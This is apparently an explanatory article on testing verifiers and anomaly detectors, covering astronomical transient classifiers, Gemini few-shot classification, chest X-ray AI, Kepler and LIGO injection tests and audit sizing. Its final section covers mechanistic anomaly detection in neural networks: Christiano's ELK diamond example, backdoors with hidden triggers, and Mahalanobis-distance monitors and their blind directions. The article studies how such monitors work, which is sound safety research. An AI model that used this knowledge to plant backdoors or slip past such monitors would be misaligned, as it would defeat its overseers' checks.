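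The second classifier is a set of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about measured quantities. The image score accounts for 86% of its "feature importance", a measure of how much the trees rely on each quantity. The most useful additions were the number of catalogued stars and galaxies nearby, the distance to the edge of the detector and the distance to the nearest catalogued object. A mark beside a bright star or at the edge of a detector is more likely to be an artifact, and a small cutout does not always show that the mark is in one of these places.

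A precision of 40% can be good enough when people check the remaining candidates. Astronomers typically look at about 120 WINTER candidates a night, after further cuts such as removing known stars.

Both rates depend on labels that may be wrong. The team labeled a detection bogus if nobody had tagged it as real, so some "false alarms" may be real objects, which would make the true precision higher. The true recall may be lower, because most of the real examples were objects that another survey had already found in visible light. WINTER is also meant to find explosions hidden by dust, which visible-light surveys miss, and the classifier may keep fewer than 90% of those.

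The training mix also affects what a score means. Suppose a classifier is trained on five bogus examples per real one and gives a detection a score of 0.5, which is an accurate probability for that mix. The evidence favours "real" by a factor of 5. In the full data, with 732 bogus detections per real one, the odds that the detection is real are 5 to 732, a probability of about 0.7%. A team that reads the score as a 50% chance will badly misjudge which detections it can dismiss.

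### Where the labels come from

Experts can label detections by eye, which is the most direct method, but it is slow and they sometimes disagree. Detections that existing software has already rejected can also serve as artifact examples. These take no extra work to collect, but they may be easier to recognise than the artifacts that get through. If any of them are real objects, the new classifier also learns to reject others like them.

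Astronomers can avoid the shortage of real examples by injecting artificial ones. Software adds a point of light to a real image, giving it the shape that a star had in that part of the image on that night, and then runs the usual subtraction. The label is certain, and the example has realistic subtraction errors around it. (Injection also has a separate use as a test of a finished verifier.)

Artifacts are harder to simulate because they have so many causes and differ from one telescope to another. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a classifier without simulating any. It uses 51,550 injected sources as the real class and labels all 43,607 detections from the actual survey as bogus. Some of those detections are real objects, so the method has to tolerate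 wrong labels.

It does so with two networks that train side by side. For each example, a network's loss is

loss = −ln(probability that the network gives to the label)

If a detection is labeled "bogus" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. A large loss can mean that either the network or the label is wrong. Each of the two networks sets aside the examples with the largest losses and passes the rest to the other to learn from. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set aside about 5% of survey detections but only 1% of injected sources, because they trust the injected labels more.

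To test this, the researchers hid injected sources among the survey detections until 35% of the "bogus" labels were wrong. Accuracy fell from 91% to 81% with ordinary training and from 92% to 87% with the paired networks. The method clearly helps, but the test somewhat favoured it because the share of examples set aside closely followed the amount of contamination, which a team using real survey data would have to estimate. Setting aside examples with large losses could also remove correctly labelled artifacts of unusual kinds, which are the examples most important for training the classifier.

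The classifier was trained without human labels, but the team tested it on objects they had labelled by hand. They inspected 342 well-observed objects and left out 36 that they could not classify, which made the test easier. The classifier took a majority vote over all the detections of each object and was right about 304 of the remaining 306. On the full survey of 3.9 million objects, the same vote flagged 269,968 as real, most of them seen on only one night. Requiring detections on at least five nights reduced the list to 1,770. This removes most one-off artifacts, but also any real object that fades quickly. It is less effective against badly subtracted stars, which can leave a mark in the same place every night.

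### When injected examples teach the wrong lesson

An injected source can look realistic and still mislead a classifier if it is in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of choosing positions in KMTNet images. One scattered sources at random, as asteroids might appear, and the other put a source near each catalogued galaxy, because supernovae and merging neutron stars usually occur in or near galaxies. They trained ten networks on each set and ten on each of two mixtures, then tested them all on real observations.

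The table gives the average results. The ten supernova-like detections came from four known events, so differences of one or two in that column mean little.

| Injected training sources | Supernova-like detections found (of 10) | Clear asteroids found (of 64) | Bogus detections accepted (of 44,427) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random positions | 5.0 | 62.3 | 3,140 |
| Near galaxies | 8.5 | 28.7 | 10,846 |
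| Mixture | 9.9 | 62.6 | 10,831 |
| Mixture without the closest to galaxies | 8.4 | 62.9 | 7,825 |

Networks trained only on sources near galaxies missed more than half of the clear asteroids. They had apparently learned to treat a nearby galaxy as a sign that a detection was real, which works for most supernovae but not for asteroids.

The same networks also accepted many variable stars, which brighten and dim but are always present. About 85% of the sources injected near galaxies were so close to the galaxy's centre that atmospheric blurring would merge the source with the centre. In these cases, the reference image shows a compact blob and the new image shows a brighter one in the same place, as they would for a variable star that had brightened. Any variable stars already in the training images were labelled "bogus", so the networks were trained on nearly identical pictures with opposite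 labels.

Lee and colleagues improved the mixture by dropping injected sources within 1.15 arcseconds of a galaxy. This removed about 3,000 false alarms and barely changed the total number of real detections. But supernova-like detections are a minority of that total, and the number found fell from 9.9 to 8.4 out of 10. The sample is too small to show that this loss is real, although a loss would make sense because some supernovae explode close to the centres of their galaxies.

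Labeling a variable star "bogus" is also a choice, since the star really has changed and the detection is not an artifact. As with the misspelled prompt, whether the change is benign structure or a genuine anomaly depends on what the team is looking for. A classifier with only two labels must group variable stars with either cosmic rays or supernovae, and either grouping gives it misleading training data.

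The KMTNet results also show that precision depends on the mix of test cases. Networks trained on random positions had a precision of 92% on tests with equal numbers of real and bogus detections, but only about 7% on the full test set, which had 299 real detections and 44,427 bogus ones. Most of the bogus detections in the full set had already passed an earlier classifier, so they were probably harder than average to identify.

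### Gemini with fifteen examples

A general-purpose language model can do the same task with far fewer labelled examples. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and 15 annotated examples for each of three surveys. Each example contained the new, reference and difference images, with an expert's verdict and a short explanation. The examples were in the prompt, so they did not change the model's weights.

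The instructions described what to look for. For instance, a real source should be round, and it can appear as a dark spot in the difference image but never in the new or reference image. Adjacent black and white patches in the difference image suggest misalignment. Gemini had to return a verdict of real or bogus, an explanation and a score for how interesting the object was.

| Survey | Candidates | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
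|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATLAS | 2,000 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| MeerLICHT | about 3,200 | 93.4% | 87.7% | 98.7% |
| Pan-STARRS | 2,000 | 94.1% | 95.4% | 93.1% |

The average accuracy was 93%. According to Stoppa and colleagues, specialised networks commonly exceed 98%, but these networks need large labelled datasets and usually return only a score.

Precision would be much lower in a survey with few real objects. The MeerLICHT results imply that about 44% of the candidates were real and that Gemini classified about 11% of the bogus ones as real. If it performed equally well on WINTER's data, which had 732 bogus detections for every real one, its precision would be just over 1%.

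The examples seem to do more than show Gemini how to format its answers. Its accuracy on MeerLICHT fell by about half a percentage point when it had 12 examples instead of 15, and by nearly seven points when it had only three. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside astronomy. A model that reads both text and images did almost as well without examples as with them on familiar kinds of image. But on microscope images of cell types it knew little about, it was close to chance without examples and improved with five of each type. Artifacts peculiar to one telescope are probably more like the unfamiliar cells, so instructions alone may not be enough for a new instrument.

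Cost also limits where a language model is useful. In the same 2026 paper, each query cost 0.55 to 2.67 cents and took 1.0 to 3.3 seconds. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile is expected to produce about 10 million alerts a night. Checking them all at that price would cost at least $55,000 a night. Stoppa and colleagues suggest using a fast network first and sending only interesting or ambiguous cases to the language model.

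### Did the hard cases really improve Gemini?

Stoppa and colleagues also asked Gemini to rate the coherence of its own explanations from 0 (a complete hallucination) to 5 (a perfect match with the images). Its scores tended to be lower when its verdict was wrong. Twelve astronomers rated 200 of the explanations on the same scale. Their average score was above 4, and they also gave lower scores when the verdict was wrong. The self-ratings could help a team decide which cases to check by hand, but a low score does not prove that a verdict is wrong, and some wrong verdicts had high scores.

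The team used the self-ratings to choose difficult MeerLICHT cases, added a few of them to the prompt and reran the classification. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.7%, or about 105 fewer errors among 3,200 candidates.

However, the team does not seem to have measured this gain on separate data. Neither the paper nor the account by Bulmus and Stoppa (2025), *Teaching Gemini to spot exploding stars with just a few examples*, describes a held-out test set. The added examples were too few to produce a gain this large just by being scored themselves, but choosing examples from the difficult cases in a dataset and then testing on the same dataset will probably make the result look better than it would on new data. The team could have avoided this by setting aside 1,000 candidates before choosing any examples.

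A later experiment makes the gain harder to interpret. About six months after the first tests, the team repeated the original method with five new sets of 15 examples. Google had updated the model in the meantime without changing its name, and average accuracy was 96.2%. The update had therefore improved accuracy almost as much as adding hard cases had, and nobody tested whether hard cases would improve the updated model further. A team that relies on a hosted model has to repeat its tests regularly, because an update can also make results worse.

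### Wrong cues in chest X-rays

A classifier trained on correct labels can still learn to detect something that tends to accompany the disease in the images, rather than the disease itself. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from different hospital systems. A network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the others, so the hospital system was a good predictor of the diagnosis in these images, but not in images from a new hospital.

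Two years later, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a similar problem with chest drains (chest tubes). In a large public collection of X-rays, most patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain. A network trained on these images did well on patients with drains but much worse on patients without them, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis. (Detectors of anomalies inside language models can pick up on names in a prompt in much the same way.)

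More training data did not remove the problem. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* describes a 2022 test of commercial software trained on more than 750,000 chest X-rays. The software produced more false alarms when patients had rib fractures, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery, all of which often accompany a pneumothorax. The researchers suspected that the software was treating these findings as evidence of a pneumothorax even after the pneumothorax had healed.

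Newer evidence on chest drains is more reassuring. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on X-rays of patients lying down at a Tokyo hospital and checked its results against CT scans, counting each side of the chest separately. A drain was present in 45% of the pneumothoraces that the software found and 42% of those that it missed, so there was no sign that it relied on drains. However, the study included only 114 pneumothoraces and could have missed a moderate effect.

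Skin folds still caused 10 of the software's 19 false alarms on the 340 sides without a pneumothorax. This does not give an error rate for skin folds, which would also require the number of folds that the software correctly ignored. The software found 61% of all pneumothoraces, including 97% of those more than 35 mm deep but only 45% of the smaller ones. It was less likely to find a pneumothorax when the patient's body was rotated.

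Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a better result for a different product in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*. The software had an AUROC of 0.965 on 125 X-rays, a set that deliberately included many skin folds. Skin folds also had no significant effect on the accuracy of 18 human readers, but bedside images from portable machines lowered it. The two studies' findings can both be true, because software can score most skin folds below most real pneumothoraces even if skin folds cause half of its few false alarms.

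Bedside X-rays are often difficult for software too. Health Imaging's *New study highlights the need to include more challenging datasets* reports that another product found only 66% of pneumothoraces in a study where nearly 70% of the X-rays were taken at the bedside. The radiologists who first read the same X-rays had an overall accuracy of 77%, compared with the software's 74%, so many of these images were hard to read. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study of hospitals in two countries, found that one product's performance at its factory threshold varied between centres, so a hospital should test such a product on its own images before relying on it.

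Some errors occur because the software receives only the image. RT Medical, a medical software company, recounts a published case in which an 81-year-old man had a pacemaker implanted on the left side of his chest, and software then flagged a pneumothorax on the right. Pneumothorax follows about 1–2% of such operations, but normally on the side where the doctor punctured the vein, and the software had no information about which side that was. The care team doubted the alarm but ordered more imaging, which showed no pneumothorax. They were right to check, because a pneumothorax on the opposite side is unlikely but possible.

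In Healio (2023), a researcher who helped compare four commercial products recommended giving such software patient information and earlier X-rays. An earlier X-ray would work much like an astronomer's reference image, and could show that a suspicious line was already there the year before. But patients change position between X-rays, so simply subtracting one image from the other would leave many more artifacts than it does with stars.

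Telling a general-purpose model what to look for does not solve the problem either. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, prompted two such models to look for signs such as the pleural line and tested them on 2,000 X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. One model found 88% of the pneumothoraces but also flagged about 72% of the patients without one (a precision of 55%). The other flagged far fewer patients without one but found only 57% of the pneumothoraces. Newer models may well do better, but these results suggest that a model that can describe a sign cannot necessarily apply it.

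### Training a verifier to give causes and abstain

The three levels of Gemini's interest score roughly match the three causes that inspectors distinguish. Stoppa and colleagues told Gemini to use "no interest" for artifacts, "low interest" for variable stars and "high interest" for explosions. For a team looking for supernovae, these are artifacts, benign structure and genuine anomalies. But the accuracy figures cover only the choice between real and bogus. The astronomers checked whether the interest score agreed with Gemini's explanation. The two nearly always agreed, but they can agree when both are wrong.

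Similarly, a high coherence score shows that an explanation fits the images, but not that the features it mentions led to the verdict. To test this, a researcher could edit one feature, for instance by removing a streak that Gemini had blamed on a cosmic ray, and see whether the verdict changed.

Gemini also had no way to answer "unresolved". Its instructions were to acknowledge contradictions and then explain its final decision. A team could treat low coherence scores as abstentions, but it would first have to measure how many errors remain above the chosen cut-off. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' classifier estimates its own uncertainty, which was higher for faint detections and for supernovae seen long before or after their peak. A team could also use this estimate to decide when the classifier should abstain. The 36 objects that experts could not classify would have been the most useful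 test of this, but the researchers had removed them.

Developers can score a model during training in a way that discourages unsupported dismissals. Suppose a correct dismissal scores 0, a request for investigation scores −1 and the dismissal of a genuine anomaly scores −200. By the rule from the inspection example, dismissing a case then has the higher expected score only when the probability of a genuine anomaly is below 0.005. Unlike ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, this encourages the model to request investigation, but the scores still depend on correct labels.

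Training a model to name the correct cause is harder, because someone has to supply the causes. When Lee and colleagues sorted KMTNet's bogus detections by hand, their six categories covered only about 37.5% of them. The rest were rare or hard to categorize. A model trained to always name a cause would have to guess at many of these, so its training examples should include some whose correct answer is "cause unknown".

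## How can a verifier be tested when the true answers are unknown?

Usually nobody knows the right answers needed to score a verifier. Astronomers can't visit a star to see whether it has a planet, and inspectors won't cut open every weld that passed. A team that wants to test a verifier therefore has to create cases with known answers and make them as realistic as it can.

A test of a verifier has to estimate both recall and precision, which astronomers call completeness and reliability. Neither figure means much alone, because a verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness, and one that accepts only the most obvious case will probably have perfect reliability.

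### Planets that the Kepler team invented

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years. A star dims slightly during a transit, when a planet passes in front of it. The Earth would dim the Sun by less than 0.01%. Software searched the records for dips that repeat at regular intervals and found 32,534 signals. A program called the Robovetter accepted 4,034 of them as planet candidates. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) explains how the team tested the Robovetter.

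To measure completeness, the team used an injection test. It added an artificial transit signal to the pixel data of each of 146,294 stars and ran the usual software. The Robovetter kept 85.2% of the artificial signals that the search had found. The search missed others, which never reached the Robovetter, so a real planet's chance of getting into the catalogue is lower than 85.2%. (Researchers can test detectors for language models in a similar way, by building anomalies into a model on purpose.)

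Reliability was harder to measure, because the team needed data with Kepler's real noise but without any planets. It made such data in two ways. The simpler one was inversion, which turns each star's brightness record upside down. A planet's 0.01% dip becomes a 0.01% rise, which the search ignores. Noise that goes up as often as down looks much the same either way, so it still produces false alarms.

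The other method, scrambling, changes the order of the years. The team put the four years of data in reverse order but kept the order within each year. Suppose a planet crosses its star on days 100, 400, 700, 1,000 and 1,300. With years of 372 days, the time Kepler takes to orbit the Sun, those transits move to days 1,216, 772, 1,072, 628 and 184. They are no longer evenly spaced, so the search should not combine them into one planet. Scrambling preserves much of the instrument's noise because each season's data stay together.

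Scrambling whole years does not hide a planet that orbits every few days, and turning an eclipse upside down creates odd bumps and dips at its edges. The team therefore removed stars with known planet candidates or eclipsing companions from both sets. The Robovetter rejected 99.6% of the remaining 28,735 simulated false alarms and wrongly accepted 119.

### Why 99.6% can still mean that half the planets are noise

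As with WINTER's detections, the reliability also depends on how many false alarms the real data contain. Thompson and colleagues calculate it as

*R* = 1 − (*N*_rejected / *N*_accepted) × (1 − *E*) / *E*

Here *E* is the share of simulated false alarms that the Robovetter rejects. In the real data, the Robovetter rejected about 28,500 signals. If these are 99.6% of all the false alarms, about 120 others got through, which is 3% of the 4,034 candidates. The catalogue is therefore about 97% reliable.

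The average combines very different results for easy and hard cases. Planets like the Earth take about a year to orbit, so Kepler recorded only three or four of their transits, and the signals are weak.

| Signals | Injected transits kept | Simulated false alarms rejected | Reliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 85.2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Weak, repeating every 200–500 days | about 74% | 98.8% | 37% |
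| The same, for stars broadly like the Sun | 76.7% | 98.9% | 50% |

In the second row, the reliability implies that the Robovetter rejected about 52 signals for each one it accepted. It rejects 98.8% of false alarms, so about 0.63 get through for every 52 it rejects. About 63 of every 100 accepted candidates are therefore noise, even though the Robovetter rejects nearly all false alarms.

This also makes the estimate very sensitive to the choice of test data. When the team used only the inverted records for the second row, the rejection rate was 98.5% and the reliability was 24%. With only the scrambled records, the rejection rate was just 0.6 percentage points higher, at 99.1%, but the reliability was about twice as high, at 51%.

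Neither the inverted nor the scrambled data contains every kind of artifact. A high-energy particle can suddenly make a pixel less sensitive, which looks like a dip in the star's brightness. Inversion turns that dip into a rise, so the test misses it. Kepler turned about every 90 days, and a star returned to the same part of the detector once a year. If that part was noisy, the star could seem to dim about every 372 days. Scrambling changes the order of the years, which makes those dips less likely to line up, so the test has fewer of these artifacts, which are difficult for the Robovetter to identify. Thompson and colleagues think that the true reliability probably lies between the two estimates. That is reasonable, but an artifact missing from both sets would make even the lower estimate too high.

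The 97% does not cover everything that can imitate a planet. Two stars that eclipse each other produce real dips, so they count as benign structure in a planet search. Turning the data upside down cannot show how many of these the Robovetter lets through. The team injected simulated eclipsing stars to measure this, but left the analysis to later work.

### Was the test independent?

*Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) notes that the inverted and scrambled records were also used to set the Robovetter's thresholds. The team chose thresholds that kept many injected transits and rejected many simulated false alarms, then adjusted them by hand. The results may therefore look better than they would on new data, as with Gemini's added examples. Thompson and colleagues mention two more scrambled sets that would allow a fairer test but were made too late for their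 analysis.

One check does suggest that the figures are not badly wrong. The Robovetter also gives each signal a score between 0 and 1, found by varying its measurements slightly 10,000 times and counting how often it would still accept the signal. Among the weak, long-period signals, a cut-off of 0.6 raises the reliability to 85% but lowers the completeness to just above 50%. If both figures are right at every cut-off, then

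number of candidates × reliability / completeness

should always give roughly the same number of real planets. It did, to within about the statistical uncertainty of the count. If the team had badly underestimated the noise among low-scoring candidates, the result would probably have fallen as the cut-off rose.

The team also compared the catalogue with planets that astronomers had already confirmed. The Robovetter had rejected 44 of these 2,279 planets (1.9%), compared with 14.8% of the injected transits. The second rate was higher because the team deliberately injected many weak, long-period signals, whereas confirmed planets tend to be easier to recognize. Testing a verifier only on well-known cases would therefore understate how often it misses real signals.

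One of the 44 rejected planets was Kepler-62f, which is not much larger than the Earth. Kepler recorded only four of its transits. One fell at the edge of a gap in the data, and the Robovetter discounted another because it coincided with signals from other stars. This left two usable transits, but the rules required three. The confirmed list is also imperfect. Three of the rejected planets had only statistical support, and a new test suggests that their dips come from a source other than the star.

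An injection test measures how well a verifier finds the kinds of signal its designers thought to inject. The catalogue contains none of the known planets that orbit a pair of stars, because their transits come at irregular times and the search cannot find them. The injected transits were regular, so the completeness figure does not reflect this gap.

### When simulated data are too clean

In *DIPS-OjOS I*, Díez Alonso, Iglesias Alvarez and colleagues (2026) looked for oddities within the transits of known planets, such as the small bump that appears when a planet crosses a dark spot on its star. Experienced amateur astronomers inspected 555 real Kepler transits and 362 simulated ones without knowing which were real. Among the simulated transits, they flagged 15.3% of the ordinary ones, 87.6% of those with starspots and 93.1% of those with a moon.

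They also flagged 363 of the real transits. Suppose that *G* of the 555 contain something genuine, and that reviewers flag 85% of these (the rounded figure that the study uses) and 15.3% of the others. Then

0.85 × *G* + 0.153 × (555 − *G*) = 363

0.697 × *G* = 278.1

*G* ≈ 399

The simulations imply that 399 of the 555 transits, or 72%, are genuinely unusual. The researchers then inspected the 363 themselves, kept 88 and discarded 275.

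If the experts were right and the reviewers flagged 85% of the genuine cases, then about 104 cases were genuine and the reviewers wrongly flagged 275 of the other 451. That is a false-positive rate of 61%, four times the rate in the simulations.

Díez Alonso and colleagues blame artifacts that the simulations lacked. The simulated records contained only white noise, which varies at random from one measurement to the next. Real records have gaps, and software does not always remove a star's own changes in brightness cleanly. Sometimes the expected curve drawn over the transit is wrong because the published orbit is wrong. Reviewers saw that these transits did not match the curve and flagged them, as instructed. The simulations had measured how often reviewers mistake random noise for a signal, but not how often they mistake an artifact for one.

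That explanation is probably right, but the calculation has another flaw. The 15.3% is an average for individual reviewers, whereas the 363 came from a group rule. A transit counted as flagged if one of the most accurate reviewers marked it, or if certain combinations of the others did. If five top reviewers each flagged 15.3% of ordinary transits independently, 56% of those transits (1 − 0.847⁵) would be flagged by at least one reviewer, even with no artifacts. Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. The team could measure it by applying the group rule to the 159 ordinary transits in the simulations.

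The count of 88 is also uncertain. It includes 41 possible starspot crossings, but a closer look supported only 26 of them. It also includes 31 transits of unusual length, probably because the published orbits need correcting. Those 31 are useful to astronomers, but they reveal an error in the reference curve rather than anything strange about the planet. Excluding them and the 15 unsupported starspot crossings leaves 42. The experts reviewed only flagged transits, so nobody knows how many genuine anomalies are among the other 192.

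The Kepler team avoided part of this problem by injecting artificial signals into real data, which left the real artifacts in place. Díez Alonso and colleagues could do the same by adding artificial starspots to real transits. They would still need a realistic set of ordinary transits to measure false alarms.

### Testing the people as well as the software

People also decide whether a signal is real, and they behave differently when they know they are being tested. LIGO therefore ran blind injections, in which a few members could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. The analysts did not know when, or whether, they had done so. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) calls such hardware injections an end-to-end test because the signal passes through the instrument.

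In 2007 one of these signals arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. An automatic rule excluded the Livingston data, and the signal did not make the main list of events. As a safeguard, LIGO's procedure included a later search of the excluded data for strong signals, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the organisers revealed the answer before the analysts reached that step. The analysts then studied the event and decided they would probably have ruled out the earthquakes as its cause. They may well be right, but they already knew the answer, so the safeguard remained untested.

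The next exercise, which was run to completion, began on 16 September 2010, when both LIGO detectors recorded what looked like two merging stars or black holes. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes how the scientists alerted telescopes, looked for instrumental causes and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. A separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. In March 2011, somebody opened an envelope in front of about 300 people in California and revealed that the signal was an injection.

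The analysts had used LIGO's usual time shifts to estimate that noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years. These shifts destroy real coincidences much as scrambling destroys regular transits. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that shifts equivalent to 200,000 years of data produced five events at least as strong. All five paired the injected signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston, and no such events remained when the analysts left out the 8 seconds around the signal. Test data meant to contain only artifacts can therefore contain part of the signal being tested. The analysts kept the five events, which made their estimate more cautious.

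The exercise also exposed unexpected errors in the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had the wrong sign for one detector. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for the errors, their results matched the envelope. A team whose verifier disagrees with the answer key should check the key too.

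This was a demanding test of the procedure, but it required little difficult judgement. The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) points out that the signal was strong enough to convince nearly everyone quickly that it was either real or a blind injection, so the test does not show what the scientists would have done with a faint one. They knew that an injection was possible, which may have made them less worried about a false discovery. The exercise also took an enormous amount of work.

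LIGO has since given up blind injections, but it still uses known ones. According to *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026), the data from the second part of the fourth observing run contain only 18 injected signals, which imitate the weak, continuous waves from spinning neutron stars. *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026) tested a search on five such signals and found four. Analysts can also hide the answers from themselves, as Tau and Whelan (2025) did for two signals in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*. They confidently detected one. They found the other only with a deeper search at its true settings, which showed that the first search had missed a signal present in the data.

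Industrial inspectors use a more routine version of this test, the probability-of-detection trial. The organisers give inspectors a mix of sound parts and parts with known cracks, then count how many cracks of each size the inspectors find. The result reflects the whole inspection process, in which Hellier and Petrie list three points where a flaw can be missed: the technique may be too insensitive, the image may be unclear, or the interpreter may overlook something obvious. A trial that gave software perfect images would test only whether it overlooks obvious flaws.

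The score therefore measures the instrument and the person together. AFGROW's handbook on aircraft structures lists the operator's ability and attitude, the material, and the working environment among the factors that affect detection. For eddy-current inspection, which finds cracks by how they disturb electric currents in metal, it gives crack sizes of 0.8–1.0 mm for manual work and 0.13–0.25 mm for automated work. Engineers are most interested in the largest crack an inspection might miss, because it is the most likely to grow into a failure before the next inspection.

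A common target for crack inspection is a 90% chance of detection, shown with 95% confidence. Inspectors meet it if they find all of 29 cracks of a given size, because with a true chance of 90% they would do so only 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of the time. But the 29 cracks have to resemble those in service, since cracks of the same length can differ in how easy they are to detect. An inspector who knows a trial is under way may also look more carefully than usual.

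### How many dismissals must a team audit?

All these tests depend on cases that somebody chose or made. To find genuine anomalies of a kind nobody expected, a team has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the cases the verifier dismissed in actual use. Reviewing the cases it flagged can't reveal wrongful dismissals.

Suppose that the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissals are wrong. As with the 600 cases needed for a limit of 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors among *n* dismissals, here 0.999ⁿ, has to be at most 0.05, so

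*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the rate, which gives 3,000. The number rises if the audit finds any genuine anomalies.

| Genuine anomalies found in the audit | Dismissals the team must audit |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

The team should fix the size of the audit in advance, because adding cases each time the audit fails gives a bad verifier several chances to pass. The auditors also have to recognise genuine anomalies. If they recognise only 80% of them, the 2,995 cases needed become about 3,740. If they make the same mistakes as the verifier, no audit is large enough to reveal those mistakes.

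Even if an audit shows a low error rate, the verifier may have missed a large share of the genuine anomalies. Suppose a verifier sorts 100,000 readings, dismisses 99,000 and flags 1,000, of which 100 are genuine. An error rate of just under 1 in 1,000 among the dismissals would still allow about 98 missed anomalies, nearly half of all the genuine ones. To show that the verifier missed fewer than 10, the team would have to audit about 25,600 dismissals, roughly a quarter of them, and find no missed anomalies.

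Measuring recall takes much less work with injection than with an audit, because the team decides how many genuine cases there are, but injection covers only the kinds of signal that the team injects. It makes sense to inject many signals of the expected kinds and use the audit to look for unexpected ones. The team can also sample borderline dismissals more heavily, if it corrects for this when estimating the overall rate.

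An audit is possible only if the dismissed cases are kept. Kepler's catalogue lists its 4,034 candidates and about 4,000 rejected signals, with the reason for each rejection. Some of the rejected signals narrowly failed a single test. The team also published the Robovetter's code and its measurements of every signal, so an astronomer who suspects that a threshold was too strict can change it and see which rejected signals become candidates.

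## How are anomalies inside a neural network detected?

Someone who checks only a model's answers will miss any fault that still produces correct answers. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such faults in how the model arrives at an answer. Researchers must first choose what to measure, because nobody has a complete account of how a large model normally works.

### What counts as the usual reason?

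Paul Christiano posed the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay for the Alignment Research Center. He imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. In every training example, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. Then, in a new situation, a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show what looks like a diamond, but no longer because the real diamond is in the vault.

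To detect this, an engineer needs the model and a number *f* that describes its output, such as how strongly it predicts a picture of a diamond. The engineer also needs a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. On those inputs, *f* varies around its average, E[*f*], for ordinary reasons. Given a new input *x*\*, Christiano asks how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

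those same reasons explain. The anomaly score measures what they leave unexplained.

Detecting anomalies inside a network differs from looking for strange inputs. A photograph of an aeroplane with a small checkerboard in one corner may look ordinary but still trigger a backdoor. The model can also recognise an aeroplane by its wings, as usual, in a photograph that may look strange because it is badly lit.

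Christiano had no definition of "reason" that a computer could apply, and wrote that finding one was a major goal. A later ARC post describes a different approach, in which researchers would follow the structure a model gains during training and use it to estimate the model's behaviour. Experimenters have meanwhile relied on measurable quantities, such as how far the activations lie from their usual values.

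Most of the experiments use backdoors, which Christiano recommended because the right answers are known and even tiny models can have backdoors. He also proposed a strict version of the test, in which the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. He suggested natural cases too, because few real faults would be as cleanly separated from normal behaviour as a backdoor is. For example, a character in a model's story may answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because it has worked out that the character wouldn't know.

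### How far are the activations from normal?

The simplest detectors assume that an unusual mechanism produces unusual activations. A common way to measure how unusual they are is the Mahalanobis distance *D*, which takes into account how the activations normally vary together:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new input and *μ* is their average over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together.

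Suppose a model has only two activations. On the trusted set, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

*D*² = (*x*₁² − 1.6 *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 0.36

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activations | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Ordinary distance from the average | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| *D*² | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 14.4 / 0.36 = 40 |
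| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Inputs A and B are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither has an activation more than two standard deviations out. A detector that checked each activation separately could not tell them apart. But B breaks the usual pattern, because one activation is high while the other is low. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, about 11% of trusted inputs are at least as unusual as A, but only about two in a billion are at least as unusual as B.

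A layer with 4,096 activations has a covariance matrix Σ with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a trusted set may contain only a few hundred examples. With fewer examples than activations, Σ has no inverse, so the formula can't be used. Engineers can blend Σ with a simpler matrix, or measure distance only along the directions in which the trusted set varies most. The second method cannot detect anomalies in the directions it leaves out.

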